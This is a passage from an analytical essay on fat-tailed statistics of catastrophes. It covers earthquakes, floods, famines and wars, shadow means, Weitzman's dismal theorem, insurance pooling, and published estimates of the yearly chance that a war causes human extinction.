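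Kagan and Jackson prefer to estimate the corner magnitude from physics. Geologists and satellites measure how fast the plates move, and over the long run earthquakes must release much of that movement. The number of moderate earthquakes and the tail exponent are fairly well known, so they can calculate the corner magnitude at which earthquakes release the required total. For zones where one plate slides under another, including the one off Tohoku, this gives 9.0 to 9.7. The result is still sensitive to errors. With an exponent of 2/3, the corner moment varies as the cube of that total, so doubling the assumed width of the fault zone shifts the corner magnitude by 0.6.

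### From physical size to deaths

The Tohoku earthquake had roughly 180 times the seismic moment of the 1976 earthquake in Tangshan, China, which had a magnitude of about 7.6. But the Tangshan earthquake killed at least 12 times as many people. Rodkin and Pisarenko (2008), in *Damage from natural disasters*, cite estimates of its death toll ranging from 240,000 to 650,000.

If deaths rose exactly as the k-th power of physical size, a tail exponent of a for size would become a/k for deaths. Real disasters don't follow this rule exactly, because k varies from place to place and an earthquake may happen to strike a city or a desert. The same events can also have different tails for deaths and for economic damage. For American tornadoes from 1970 to 2011, *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* (2014) estimates an exponent of about 1 for deaths and 0.5 for damage to property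 and crops.

The same paper suggests how protection could thin the tail of losses. If site values have a tail exponent of a, and a site's vulnerability (the share of its value lost) is proportional to its value raised to the power η, the exponent for losses is a/(1 + η). For example, if town populations had an exponent of 1 and the share of people killed were inversely proportional to the square root of population (η = −0.5), the exponent for deaths would be 2.

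Most published estimates for deaths are much lower. *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities* (Nishenko and Barton, 1995) compared twentieth-century disasters in the United States. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti used worldwide EM-DAT data for 1900–2013.

| Deaths from | Events fitted | a | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | The 150 deadliest, 1900–1999 | 0.71 | Rodkin and Pisarenko |
| Earthquakes | More than 1,000 deaths | 0.51 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
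| Storms | More than 100 deaths | 0.65 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| All disasters pooled, including epidemics | More than 5,000 deaths | 0.48 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| US earthquakes and hurricanes | Twentieth century | 0.4–0.6 | Nishenko and Barton |
| US floods and tornadoes | Twentieth century | 1.3–1.4 | Nishenko and Barton |

The two worldwide estimates for earthquakes differ by more than their stated errors, even though they cover many of the same events, so the choice of catalog and threshold matters. Nishenko and Barton's figures are rough because they fitted straight lines by least squares, but the gap between their two groups is too wide for the fitting method to explain.

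### Where the power law fails

Floods don't follow a single power law. *Floods have become less deadly* (Jonkman, Curran and Bouwer, 2024) counts 5,582 floods that killed at least one person between 1975 and 2022, or about 116 a year. About 60 a year killed at least five people, and about 10 killed more than 100. These counts imply an exponent of 0.4 between one death and five, and 0.6 between five and 100. *Global to regional overview of floods fatality* (Hamidifar and Nones, 2021) lists only two inland floods since 1975 with more than 10,000 deaths, which implies an exponent of about 1.2 between 100 deaths and 10,000. The exponent rises steadily with the death toll, which looks more like a lognormal than a power law, though the last estimate rests on just two events.

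Coastal floods make up only 127 of the 5,582 floods, but they account for most floods with more than 1,000 deaths. The deadliest tropical cyclone on record, which hit what is now Bangladesh in 1970, killed 300,000 to 500,000 people according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), mostly through its storm surge.

Some tails seem to end abruptly. For most of the eight countries that Nishenko and Barton studied, earthquake deaths followed a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes, but in Iran and Turkey the line broke off between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Nishenko and Barton think that fragile mud-brick and rubble houses had already pushed losses close to the maximum possible. In 1968, for example, an earthquake destroyed every building in the Iranian village of Dasht-e Bayaz and killed 74% of the inhabitants. Their explanation is plausible, but few events lie near the end of any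 curve, and chance can produce a similar break.

Rodkin and Pisarenko estimated the death toll at which the power law stops holding for developed and developing countries. In developed countries it fell from 95,000 in 1900–1959 to 24,000 in 1960–1999, while in developing countries it barely changed, from 270,000 to 260,000. These figures describe disasters expected every few decades, so death tolls can exceed them, as in the 2004 Sumatra earthquake and tsunami, which killed 320,000 people by Rodkin and Pisarenko's count.

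When the tail is this heavy, cumulative disaster deaths can accelerate even if the underlying risk is constant, because a longer record is more likely to include a giant event. A stationary process with a tail exponent of 0.71 should produce a total that grows as time raised to the power of about 1/0.71, or 1.4. Rodkin and Pisarenko found a power of 1.6 for earthquake deaths in the twentieth century, which is easy to misread as a worsening trend.

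There is better evidence of real change for floods. Jonkman and colleagues found that the average number of deaths per flood fell significantly between 1975 and 2022, even among floods that killed more than 1,000 people. They attribute part of the decline to forecasts, warnings and flood defenses. But the share of affected people who died rose in low-income countries.

### Famine

Droughts and floods used to be the deadliest natural disasters, but they now kill few people, and earthquakes tend to be the deadliest, according to Our World in Data's *Natural disasters*. Much of this change reflects the decline of famine.

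In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt lists 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eight were famines, more than any other type. The table in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, includes the Bengal famine of 1769–1773, which killed 10 million people, and famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere in 1876–1879, which killed 17 million.

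Bad weather started many famines, but government policy often determined how many people died. During the Bengal famine, the East India Company kept collecting taxes after the harvest failed. In China between 1959 and 1961, officials took grain from farmers based on inflated harvest reports. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines don't occur in functioning democracies, where voters and a free press can punish a government that lets people starve.

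Steinhardt also counted smaller famines, including any that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population. There were nine in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second half, which ended in 1961. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of at most one of the ten falling in the second half would have been about 1%. For major wars the counts are five and one, and the same calculation gives 11%, so the evidence of a decline is much stronger for famine. As with wars, measuring deaths by share of population exaggerates the fall, since 0.1% of humanity was about 1.6 million people in 1900 and 6 million in 2000. Several famines since 1961 have killed hundreds of thousands of people, which is still far below the 0.1% threshold.

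Steinhardt attributes the decline to better production and storage of food, which he hopes will last. Changes in government probably mattered too. A forecaster in 1950 who relied on the previous 50 years would have expected nine more such famines by 2000. Knowing that the causes were changing would have improved that forecast more than a better estimate of the tail. The low rate since then depends on those causes, so a war or political collapse that cut off food supplies could raise it again.

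### Seventeen catastrophes

To get a starting point for forecasts about AI, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labor, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Seventeen events killed more than 1% of the world population, and 11 of them began after 1500, which gives a rate of about 0.02 a year, or two per century.

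For larger events, he used a curve in which frequency is inversely proportional to the share of people killed, which is equivalent to a tail exponent of 1. On this curve, events that kill at least 10% of humanity should happen about once in 500 years, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

The second rate is much less secure than the first. Only two events on the list killed more than 10% of humanity, the plague of Justinian and the Black Death, and both came before 1500. Steinhardt's estimate therefore combines the frequency of catastrophes since 1500 with a slope that depends on two much older plagues. The table shows what happens when maximum likelihood is used to estimate the slope from his list:

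| Events used for the slope | a | Return period of an event that kills 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's approximation | 1 | 500 years |
| All 17 | 1.4 | 1,100 years |
| The 11 since 1500 | 2.7 | 22,000 years |

With so few events, the standard errors are large, about 0.3 for the full list and 0.8 for the shorter one. The full list doesn't rule out an exponent of 1. A direct count also gives a return period of about 1,100 years, based on two such events in about 2,250 years. That count misses any events that nobody recorded.

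The list has other weaknesses, several of which Steinhardt acknowledges:

- **Uncertain tolls.** The draft gives the Second World War 70 million deaths in one table and 91 million in another. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961, with 29 million deaths, falls just short of 1%, and one million more would have put it on the list.
- **Missing events.** Among events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, the yearly rate since 1500 is five times the rate between AD 1 and 1500. The 1% list has no famine before 1315, which probably reflects lost records.
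- **Overlapping causes.** Steinhardt counts the Taiping Rebellion twice in the larger dataset, once as a war and once as a famine. Hamidifar and Nones similarly report a toll of 2 million for a Chinese flood in 1959, but nobody can separate the flood's victims from those of the famine that followed.
- **The ten-year limit.** The limit excludes the European colonization of the Americas, which killed 5.2% of humanity by the draft's figures, because it lasted two centuries.

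The period since about 1960 has been calm. If 1% events occur twice per century on average, the chance of none between 1946 and 2025 is about 19%, so their absence proves little. The smaller events are more informative. Steinhardt counts 16 famines, major wars and epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century and three in the second. He found no significant change in the rate between 1500 and 1900, and he suspects that better records explain much of the peak between 1850 and 1950.

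### What pooling gains and hides

A pooled list gives a direct estimate of how often a disaster of any kind reaches a given size, which planners often need to know. It also contains more events than a list of a single hazard, and it can include disasters with several causes without forcing them into one category.

But the slope of a pooled curve can be misleading. If each hazard follows its own power law, the total rate of events larger than x is:

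λ₁(x/u)^(−a₁) + λ₂(x/u)^(−a₂) + …

The hazard with the smallest exponent dominates eventually, however rare it is among small events. Nishenko and Barton's return periods for American disasters show this happening:

| Disaster | At least 10 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 0.3 years | 167 years |
| Floods | 0.5 years | 250 years |
| Hurricanes | 2 years | 16 years |
| Earthquakes | 9 years | 67 years |

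Hurricanes and earthquakes account for about 10% of the disasters with at least 10 deaths but 89% of those with at least 1,000. A single power law fitted to the pooled totals, with an exponent of 0.92, would predict a disaster with 10,000 deaths every 94 years. Extending the four curves separately gives one every 36 years. That rate may be too high, since the deadliest American disaster of the twentieth century, the Galveston hurricane of 1900, killed about 8,000 people, and even the component with the heaviest tail can stop following its power law.

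Steinhardt's list is also a mixture. Each of its eight famines killed between 1.2% and 1.7% of humanity, and a power law fitted to them alone has an exponent of about 3.8, compared with about 0.9 for the nine wars and epidemics. Six of the 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity were famines. If famines on that scale never returned, the rate of such events would fall by more than half, but the chance of losing 10% of humanity would hardly change.

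## Expected losses when the average does not settle

To decide how much a measure against war or disease is worth, planners usually multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results. This sum, called the expected loss or mean, is infinite under the power-law tails fitted to wars and epidemics, so planners have to estimate it in another way or decide without it.

### How the observed average behaves

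In a power law with tail exponent a, the largest of n events is typically about n^(1/a) times the threshold. If a is below 1, the largest event grows faster than n, so it keeps a substantial share of the total however long the list becomes, and the average grows roughly as n^(1/a − 1). With Clauset's exponent of 0.53 for interstate wars, a list ten times as long has an average nearly eight times as large. Most of this growth comes in jumps when an enormous event occurs.

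Cirillo and Taleb give an average of 13.9 million deaths for the 25 epidemics above their threshold of 200,000. Without the Black Death, the average would be 8.8 million.

Even a finite mean can be unrepresentative of most observations or hard to estimate. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the example of a lognormal distribution in which 85% of observations fall below the mean. It also considers a power law with an exponent of about 1.13, which has a finite mean. Estimating that mean as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve takes about 10^14 observations.

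### A mean that depends on the cap

The simplest way to allow for the limit that world population sets on any war's toll is to cut the power law off at a maximum H and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. For an exponent below 1, this gives a finite mean:

mean = [a/(1 − a)] · u · [(H/u)^(1−a) − 1] / [1 − (u/H)^a]

With a = 0.53, a threshold u of 7,061 deaths and a cap of 8 billion, the median war kills about 26,000 people and the mean is about 5.6 million. About 97% of wars fall below the mean.

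Lowering the cap to 800 million leaves the median almost unchanged but cuts the mean to 1.9 million, about a third of its former value. With the higher cap, about two thirds of the expected loss comes from wars that kill more than 800 million people. Only about one in 680 wars above the threshold would be that large, and no war that large has ever happened.

Historians with a record of 51 such wars would usually underestimate the mean. If the capped curve were exactly right, a typical list of 51 wars would have an average of about 750,000 deaths, and about 84% of lists would have an average below 5.6 million. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean would take about 46,000 wars, or more than 160,000 years of data at the rate since 1823.

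This example illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The exponent comes from battle deaths in wars no larger than the Second World War, but the calculation extends the curve to tolls nearly 500 times that war's. Battle deaths also could not reach 8 billion, because there are far fewer soldiers than that.

### The shadow mean

A hard cutoff makes a toll just below the cap possible and one just above it impossible, with no gradual decline in between. Cirillo and Taleb use a smoother method for their conflict data, which they scale to the world population of 2015. Here Y is the toll of a war, L is the threshold of 145,000 deaths and H is the cap of 7.2 billion. The method has four steps:

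1. Convert each toll to a "dual" value with no upper limit, Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the dual values. This gives a shape parameter ξ of 1.59 and a scale σ of about 497,000.
3. Convert the fitted curve back with Y = H − (H − L) · exp[(L − Z)/H], so that no toll can exceed H.
4. Calculate the mean of the resulting distribution, which they call the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

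The first step hardly changes the toll of any recorded war. The Second World War's scaled toll of 228 million becomes 232 million. But a toll of 3.6 billion would become 5 billion, and the death of 99% of humanity would become 33 billion. The dual values can have an infinite mean without contradiction because the last conversion brings even the largest of them back below H.

With a = 1/ξ and k = aσ/H, the shadow mean is:

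E[Y] = L + (H − L) · e^k · k^a · Γ(1 − a, k)

Here Γ(1 − a, k) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(−a) · e^(−t) from k to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths for wars above the threshold, 2.08 times the sample mean of 17.7 million. They conclude that the sample mean seriously understates the danger of war.

The direction of this correction is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Putting the published values of ξ and σ into the formula gives about 30.5 million, or 1.7 times the sample mean. Varying ξ by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 22 million to 42 million.

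Cirillo and Taleb's ratio of nearly 3 for a threshold of 50,000 deaths is even less reliable. Their shadow means for thresholds of 50,000, 100,000 and 145,000 differ by the same amounts as the thresholds themselves, as if they had used the same distribution of deaths above the threshold for all three. Adjusting the scale of that distribution to the lowest threshold would reduce its shadow mean by about a fifth.

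The estimate for epidemics has a similar problem. They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths and compare it with the average of 13.9 million for epidemics above the threshold. Their published parameters imply a shadow mean of about 57 million for epidemics of that size. The formula gives 20.1 million only with a smaller scale parameter that describes all 72 epidemics on the list. If they used that scale, the right comparison is with the average for the whole list, 4.9 million, and the gap is much wider than they report.

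### The shape of the tail near the cap

Cirillo and Taleb tested their result for wars by raising the cap from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, which increased the shadow mean by about 9%. This shows that the exact position of the cap matters little, but not whether the tail approaches it in the way they assume. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe two alternatives. One is the hard cutoff, and the other keeps the original curve but counts every toll above the cap as equal to it. The table compares the three, using the same parameters for each:

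| End of the tail | Mean, interstate war example | Mean, Cirillo and Taleb's war fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | 5.6 million | 21 million |
| Dual distribution | 9.3 million | 31 million |
| Larger tolls counted as the cap | 10.5 million | 34 million |

Taleb and Cirillo write that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, but with fixed parameters it gives a lower one here. They prefer the dual distribution because it has no "cliff" at the cap and lets them use extreme value theory. These are good mathematical reasons, but they are not evidence about how wars behave when they threaten most of humanity. About 63% of the shadow mean for wars comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share of the world's population than any on record, so historical data can't show which row of the table is right.

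### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A related problem arises in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The argument assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. In a common economic model, marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, that value grows without limit.

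Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If the spread of the curve is known, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite, because the probability of a disaster falls fast enough as its severity rises. But people must estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be larger than they think. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail.

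Let w be the fall in the logarithm of consumption. The probability of a large w now declines only as a power of w, while marginal utility grows as e^(ηw). The exponential growth eventually outpaces the power-law decline, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More data make the tail exponent larger, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite exponent. For death tolls, by contrast, the mean is infinite only if a is 1 or less.

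Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost all its income to secure a little more future consumption, which Weitzman did not recommend. He limited the expected loss by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization's collapse. If η is 2 and civilization is worth 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of current consumption. If civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption in the worst case is worth about 100 times as much as it is with the 1% minimum. The expected loss can therefore depend mainly on the value placed on civilization, which nobody knows.

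### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the assumption that consumption becomes infinitely valuable as it approaches zero. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000). But societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

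Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, made the same objection and showed that a heavy tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Pindyck compared an exponential and a power-law distribution of future warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, and assumed that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of today's level. If η is 2 and marginal utility has no limit, expected marginal utility is 13 times today's under the exponential and infinite under the power law. If marginal utility stops rising at 8°C, the figures are 12.2 for the exponential and 11.0 for the power law, because moderately high temperatures are more likely under the exponential. If it stops rising at 15°C, they are 13.0 and 17.1, so the choice of limit determines which distribution justifies more spending.

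Nordhaus also looked for evidence in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls in output per person of at least 15% over ten years had a tail exponent of about 4.2. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. Nordhaus concluded that the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply, since with an exponent of 3 the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4.

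The conclusion depends on which exponent is used. Nordhaus derived the condition for the exponent of the density of consumption near zero, which is one lower than the tail exponent he estimated. After conversion, the theorem requires a risk aversion of only 3 for a tail exponent of 3, and about 2.4 for the exponent estimated from the largest falls. Pindyck considers both 2 and 3 well within the usual range for risk aversion. The data therefore don't rule out the theorem, though they come from single countries, which can receive outside help, unlike the world as a whole.

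Weitzman (2009) replied to an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argued that replacing infinity with a large finite number doesn't solve the problem if the number depends on obscure assumptions about the tail. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, try many assumptions about extreme outcomes, and tell policymakers when the choice of assumptions changes the answer.

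Later work has not settled whether climate damage has the kind of tail the theorem requires. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) know of no study that tested whether the estimated probabilities of extreme warming fall as a power law or exponentially. Almost no data exist on how economies perform after warming of 7°C or more. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), the published version of the critique, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

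### Why pooling risks can fail

Insurers normally reduce risk by combining many independent policies, because a bad year for one customer is an ordinary year for most others. With a heavy enough tail, this can make matters worse. A very large total usually comes from one enormous loss, so for n independent losses from the same power law:

P(average > x) ≈ n · P(X > n·x) = n^(1−a) · P(X > x)

A larger pool makes an extreme average less likely if a is above 1 and more likely if a is below 1. If a is exactly 1, pooling has no effect.

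Suppose ten insurers each cover one risk. Losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with an exponent of 0.53. Each insurer can pay up to $1 billion, so on its own it has a 2.6% chance of failing. If the insurers share all losses equally, they all fail together when the total exceeds $10 billion, which has a probability of about 7.6%. With an exponent of 1.5, sharing losses would instead cut each insurer's chance of failure by about two thirds.

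A limit on each claim can make pooling work again. If no policy pays more than $5 billion, a single loss can't exhaust the pool, and the chance of failure falls below 1%. Customers or governments then bear any loss above the limit. Taleb and Cirillo point out that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, almost always cap their contracts, but that many capped contracts covering the same source of risk can still add up to an enormous loss. A world war or pandemic is such a source, since it would affect most of an insurer's customers at once.

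### The dispute over point forecasts

In the debate over COVID-19 forecasts, Taleb and colleagues argued that predicting a single number for a heavy-tailed quantity is unscientific, even if the prediction is right. As a rule of thumb, they treat any quantity with a tail exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. They think forecasters should study the exponent instead, because it can be estimated from far fewer events than the mean can.

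Taleb and colleagues were answering the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two coauthors, who had criticized the record of COVID-19 forecasts. Ioannidis wanted better data before governments took drastic measures. He and his coauthors also argued that a list of major epidemics is biased because it omits the tens of millions of outbreaks that must have ended after a couple of deaths. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory is meant for studying only large events, and that Cirillo and Taleb had defined their subject as epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths.

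This reply is correct for epidemics already known to have passed 1,000 deaths. But a forecaster facing a new outbreak also needs to know how many outbreaks get that far, which can't be estimated without counting the small ones.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Taleb and colleagues quote, agreed that point forecasts are close to useless but added that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard. It is easier to forecast the chance that a loss will exceed a given size. Taleb (2020) accepts that such probabilities can be forecast but considers them useless for managing risk, because they don't measure how large the loss would be. That goes too far, since the Dutch sea defenses that Taleb and colleagues hold up as good practice are built for water levels with a very small chance of being exceeded.

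### Deciding without a stable mean

Builders of sea defenses plan for a quantile, the level that events exceed with a chosen probability. Quantiles exist even when the mean is infinite. In the interstate war example, 1% of wars above the threshold kill more than 42 million people without a cap, or 38 million with a hard cutoff at 8 billion, so the cap matters little. The exponent matters much more, since moving it one standard error in either direction gives uncapped quantiles from 15 million to 157 million.

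A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the events beyond it are. Halving the tolls of the deadliest 0.5% of wars would leave the 1% quantile unchanged. Taleb therefore favors expected shortfall, a measure insurers use that averages the losses beyond a quantile. But when a is below 1, expected shortfall is infinite unless tolls are capped, and with a cap it depends heavily on how the tail ends.

Another option is to count losses only up to a limit. If every toll above 10 million counts as 10 million, the average in the war example is between 440,000 and 450,000 under all three versions of the cap. This makes sense for an insurer whose contract has such a limit. A government can't use it to value lives, because it treats a war that kills a billion people as no worse than one that kills 10 million.

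Precaution requires less calculation. For risks that can multiply and threaten survival, Taleb and colleagues would demand evidence that something is harmless before allowing it, and would act early, while prevention is cheap. They also cite Weitzman's dismal theorem as showing that cost-benefit analysis is a mistake when survival is at stake, a stronger conclusion than Weitzman drew. A precautionary rule is most useful when one option is clearly safer, and gives less guidance when the alternatives carry catastrophic risks of their own. Weitzman raised this problem for nuclear power and geoengineering as responses to climate change, and asked whether a precautionary principle would freeze all progress if taken too literally.

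Planners can also compare measures by the share of the expected loss each would remove. In the war example with a hard cutoff, preventing every war that would kill fewer than a million people would eliminate 93% of wars above the threshold but only 1.3% of the expected loss. Stopping half of the wars that reach 100 million deaths from growing any further would reduce the expected loss by 39%. With the other two versions of the cap, this reduction is 43% or 44%, although the mean is much higher. The ranking of the two measures is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the expected loss.

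This comparison still depends on the fitted curve and on whether anyone could stop such a war. Nordhaus similarly argues that even if the expected damage from asteroids were unlimited, the worst collisions would be irrelevant to policy if nothing could prevent them. A ranking also doesn't establish whether the better measure is worth its cost. That depends on how many lives it would save, and in the example that number is roughly twice as high when larger tolls are counted as the cap as it is with the hard cutoff.

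## Estimating events larger than any on record

Most of the expected loss under a capped power law comes from wars far larger than any on record. A forecaster estimating the chance of a war that kills everyone has to extend Clauset's curve to 480 times the battle deaths of the Second World War.

Extending the tail beyond the record assumes that the process behind ordinary large wars also produces the largest possible ones, and that nothing new limits or amplifies the death toll as wars grow. With a tail exponent of 0.53, about 30% of the wars that reach any given size go on to reach ten times that size. This describes wars that have killed 10,000 soldiers fairly well. Applying it to wars that had killed 800 million people implies that about three in ten of them would go on to kill everyone.

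### Extending the war curve to everyone alive

With Clauset's estimates and a population of 8 billion, the calculation is short:

chance that a war above the threshold kills more than 8 billion = (8 billion/7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.00062

yearly chance = (1/1.91) × (51/95) × 0.00062 ≈ 0.00017, or about 1 in 5,800

Counting only battle deaths, the chance is 1.7% per century. If total deaths were 4.4 times battle deaths, as in the Second World War, the chance would be about 1 in 2,600 per year.

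Bear Braumoeller's power law gives a similar estimate. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?* (2023) quotes a passage saying that, under this power law, each war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. With one war every two years, the annual chance is about 1 in 6,700. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Braumoeller and Clauset fitted the same kind of curve to much the same wars.

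Stephen Clare used Braumoeller's figure to put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%, after allowing for the possibility that war has declined. Clare and Rani Martin reviewed seven studies that fitted a power law to war deaths. Only two had tried other curves, and in both at least one alternative also fitted. Clare and Martin found no technological reason why war deaths would be capped below extinction, now that weapons can kill on a far larger scale than in the nineteenth century.

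Clauset's median forecast of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, according to Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*. A simple calculation gives almost the same median and a 5% chance of such a war within a century. Nautilus also reports a 5% chance that the wait is under 400 years and a 95% chance that it is under 11,000. This range can't describe waiting times at a constant rate, because a median of 1,339 years would then imply a 5% chance of such a war within about 100 years. It more likely shows how much the typical wait varies between fitted curves.

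Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He uses them to examine whether the process that produces wars has stayed the same throughout history. If it had, a billion-death war would probably have happened already, so the process must have changed at some point before the last two centuries. That conclusion is safe but unsurprising, since fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800.

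### From one in thousands to practically zero

Grilo's own estimate is about two billion times lower than Clare's. He calculated combatant deaths as a share of world population for each year from 1816 to 2014, and kept the deadliest tenth of the years. The highest share was 0.15%. He fitted 111 types of curve to the logarithms of these shares and took the median result from the 100 best fits. He assumed that combatants make up half of the dead and got a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 16 trillion.

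The individual curves gave very different estimates. A power law gave 1 in 8,200, while a generalized Pareto distribution gave zero because the fitted curve had an upper limit. Grilo points out that extreme value theory predicts a generalized Pareto tail, but the theory applies to the tolls themselves and he fitted their logarithms, as he acknowledges in a footnote. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the same family of curves to the tolls of whole conflicts. Without a cap, their curve gives about 1 in 4,500 a year if conflicts keep occurring at the rate since 1500.

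The threshold for including data can matter just as much. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, fitted power laws to yearly deaths from conflicts between 1400 and 2000. Fitting the deadliest half or so of the years gave an extinction probability of about 1 in 8,000, while fitting only the deadliest 32 gave 1 in 110 billion. Grilo considers the second estimate more relevant because those years are furthest out in the tail.

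However, these 32 years are not 32 separate events. The deadliest years in the data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War, which spanned 31 calendar years. If a catalog spreads a war's deaths evenly over its duration, the war appears as a cluster of years with similar death tolls, and a curve fitted to that cluster falls very steeply at higher tolls.

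That war's prominence also depends on a correction for lost records. Grilo assumed that the catalog includes 4% of conflict deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900. Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalog, supplied these figures and described them as little better than a wild guess. Without the correction, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars.

In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Grilo applied the same correction to epidemics since 1500. The estimated yearly chance of extinction was 0.02% with a threshold of 0.2% of humanity, 0.08% with a threshold of 1.3%, and 10^(−34) with only the two deadliest years. Grilo dismisses the last figure because it depends on only two data points, and concludes that past data do not rule out extinction by pandemic.

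The corrected data are not believable, though. The tolls of the six deadliest years, all between 1519 and 1548, add up to about half of humanity, whereas Steinhardt's draft puts the toll of the entire colonization of the Americas, over two centuries, at 5.2%. In 1520 the correction multiplies recorded deaths by about 16, even though historians are least likely to have missed the largest epidemics.

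### Which choice matters most

The table shows how changing one choice affects the estimated yearly chance that war kills everyone. The lognormal is the one compared earlier with Clauset's power law.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit, with a power law | Deaths per war: 1 in 8,100 | Share of humanity killed per year: 1 in 8,200 | 1.02 |
| Deaths counted | All deaths: 1 in 2,600 | Battle deaths: 1 in 5,800 | 2.2 |
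| Curve | Power law: 1 in 5,800 | Lognormal: 1 in 1 million | 180 |
| Years used to fit the tail | Deadliest half or so: 1 in 8,000 | Deadliest 32: 1 in 110 billion | 14 million |

The close match in the first row is partly luck, because Clare's figure counts only battle deaths and allows for a decline in war. But the choice of unit affects the estimate much less than the shape of the tail beyond the largest recorded event. Raising the threshold is effectively another way of choosing that shape.

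How a forecaster combines the curves can matter even more. In one of Grilo's comparisons, 33 curves gave practically no risk and a 34th gave 0.02% a year. The median is practically zero, while the mean is about 6 in a million a year. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Grilo, argued for something close to the mean. Grilo prefers the median because the mean hardly changes when a very low estimate becomes even lower.

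The mean, weighted by each curve's plausibility, is the better choice here because at most one curve can be right. To get an answer as low as 1 in 16 trillion, a forecaster would have to give Clauset's power law a weight of less than one in two billion. Fifty-one wars are too few to justify that much confidence, since the data barely distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Even a 1% weight on the power law raises the answer to about 1 in 580,000 a year.

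Giving Grilo's curves equal weight would also be wrong. Some imply a yearly extinction risk of almost 3%, which would have given humanity about a 0.2% chance of surviving from 1816 to 2014, so they deserve very little weight. Clauset told Grilo that the calculations "are fun, but they are not science", and advised testing which curves are statistically plausible before averaging over them.

Clare accepted that his own estimate was probably too high but thought Grilo's was much too low. He argued that the Second World War was so large partly because new weapons and a more connected world had changed the distribution of war sizes, and that the distribution has probably changed again since.

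### Why the tail might bend

The estimated chance of an extreme war, like the mean death toll, depends on how the power law ends at the world's population. If Clauset's curve stops abruptly at 8 billion deaths, the yearly chance of a war that kills more than 90% of humanity is about 1 in 100,000. If tolls above 8 billion instead count as the death of everyone, that chance is about 1 in 5,400.

The tail could also start to fall faster at much lower death tolls. Armies in the Second World War mobilized somewhat more than 100 million people, so a billion battle deaths would require far larger forces or a much broader definition of a combatant. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more people, and that a war can add only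 so many allies and fronts. Their evidence came from 13 wars, and Clauset warns that data from a true power law often look too steep at the far end by chance.

Exhaustion may not stop a war before most of a country's people have died. By some estimates, more than half of Paraguay's population died in the war of 1864–1870. But killing most of one country's population is much easier than killing everyone on Earth. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to respond in time.

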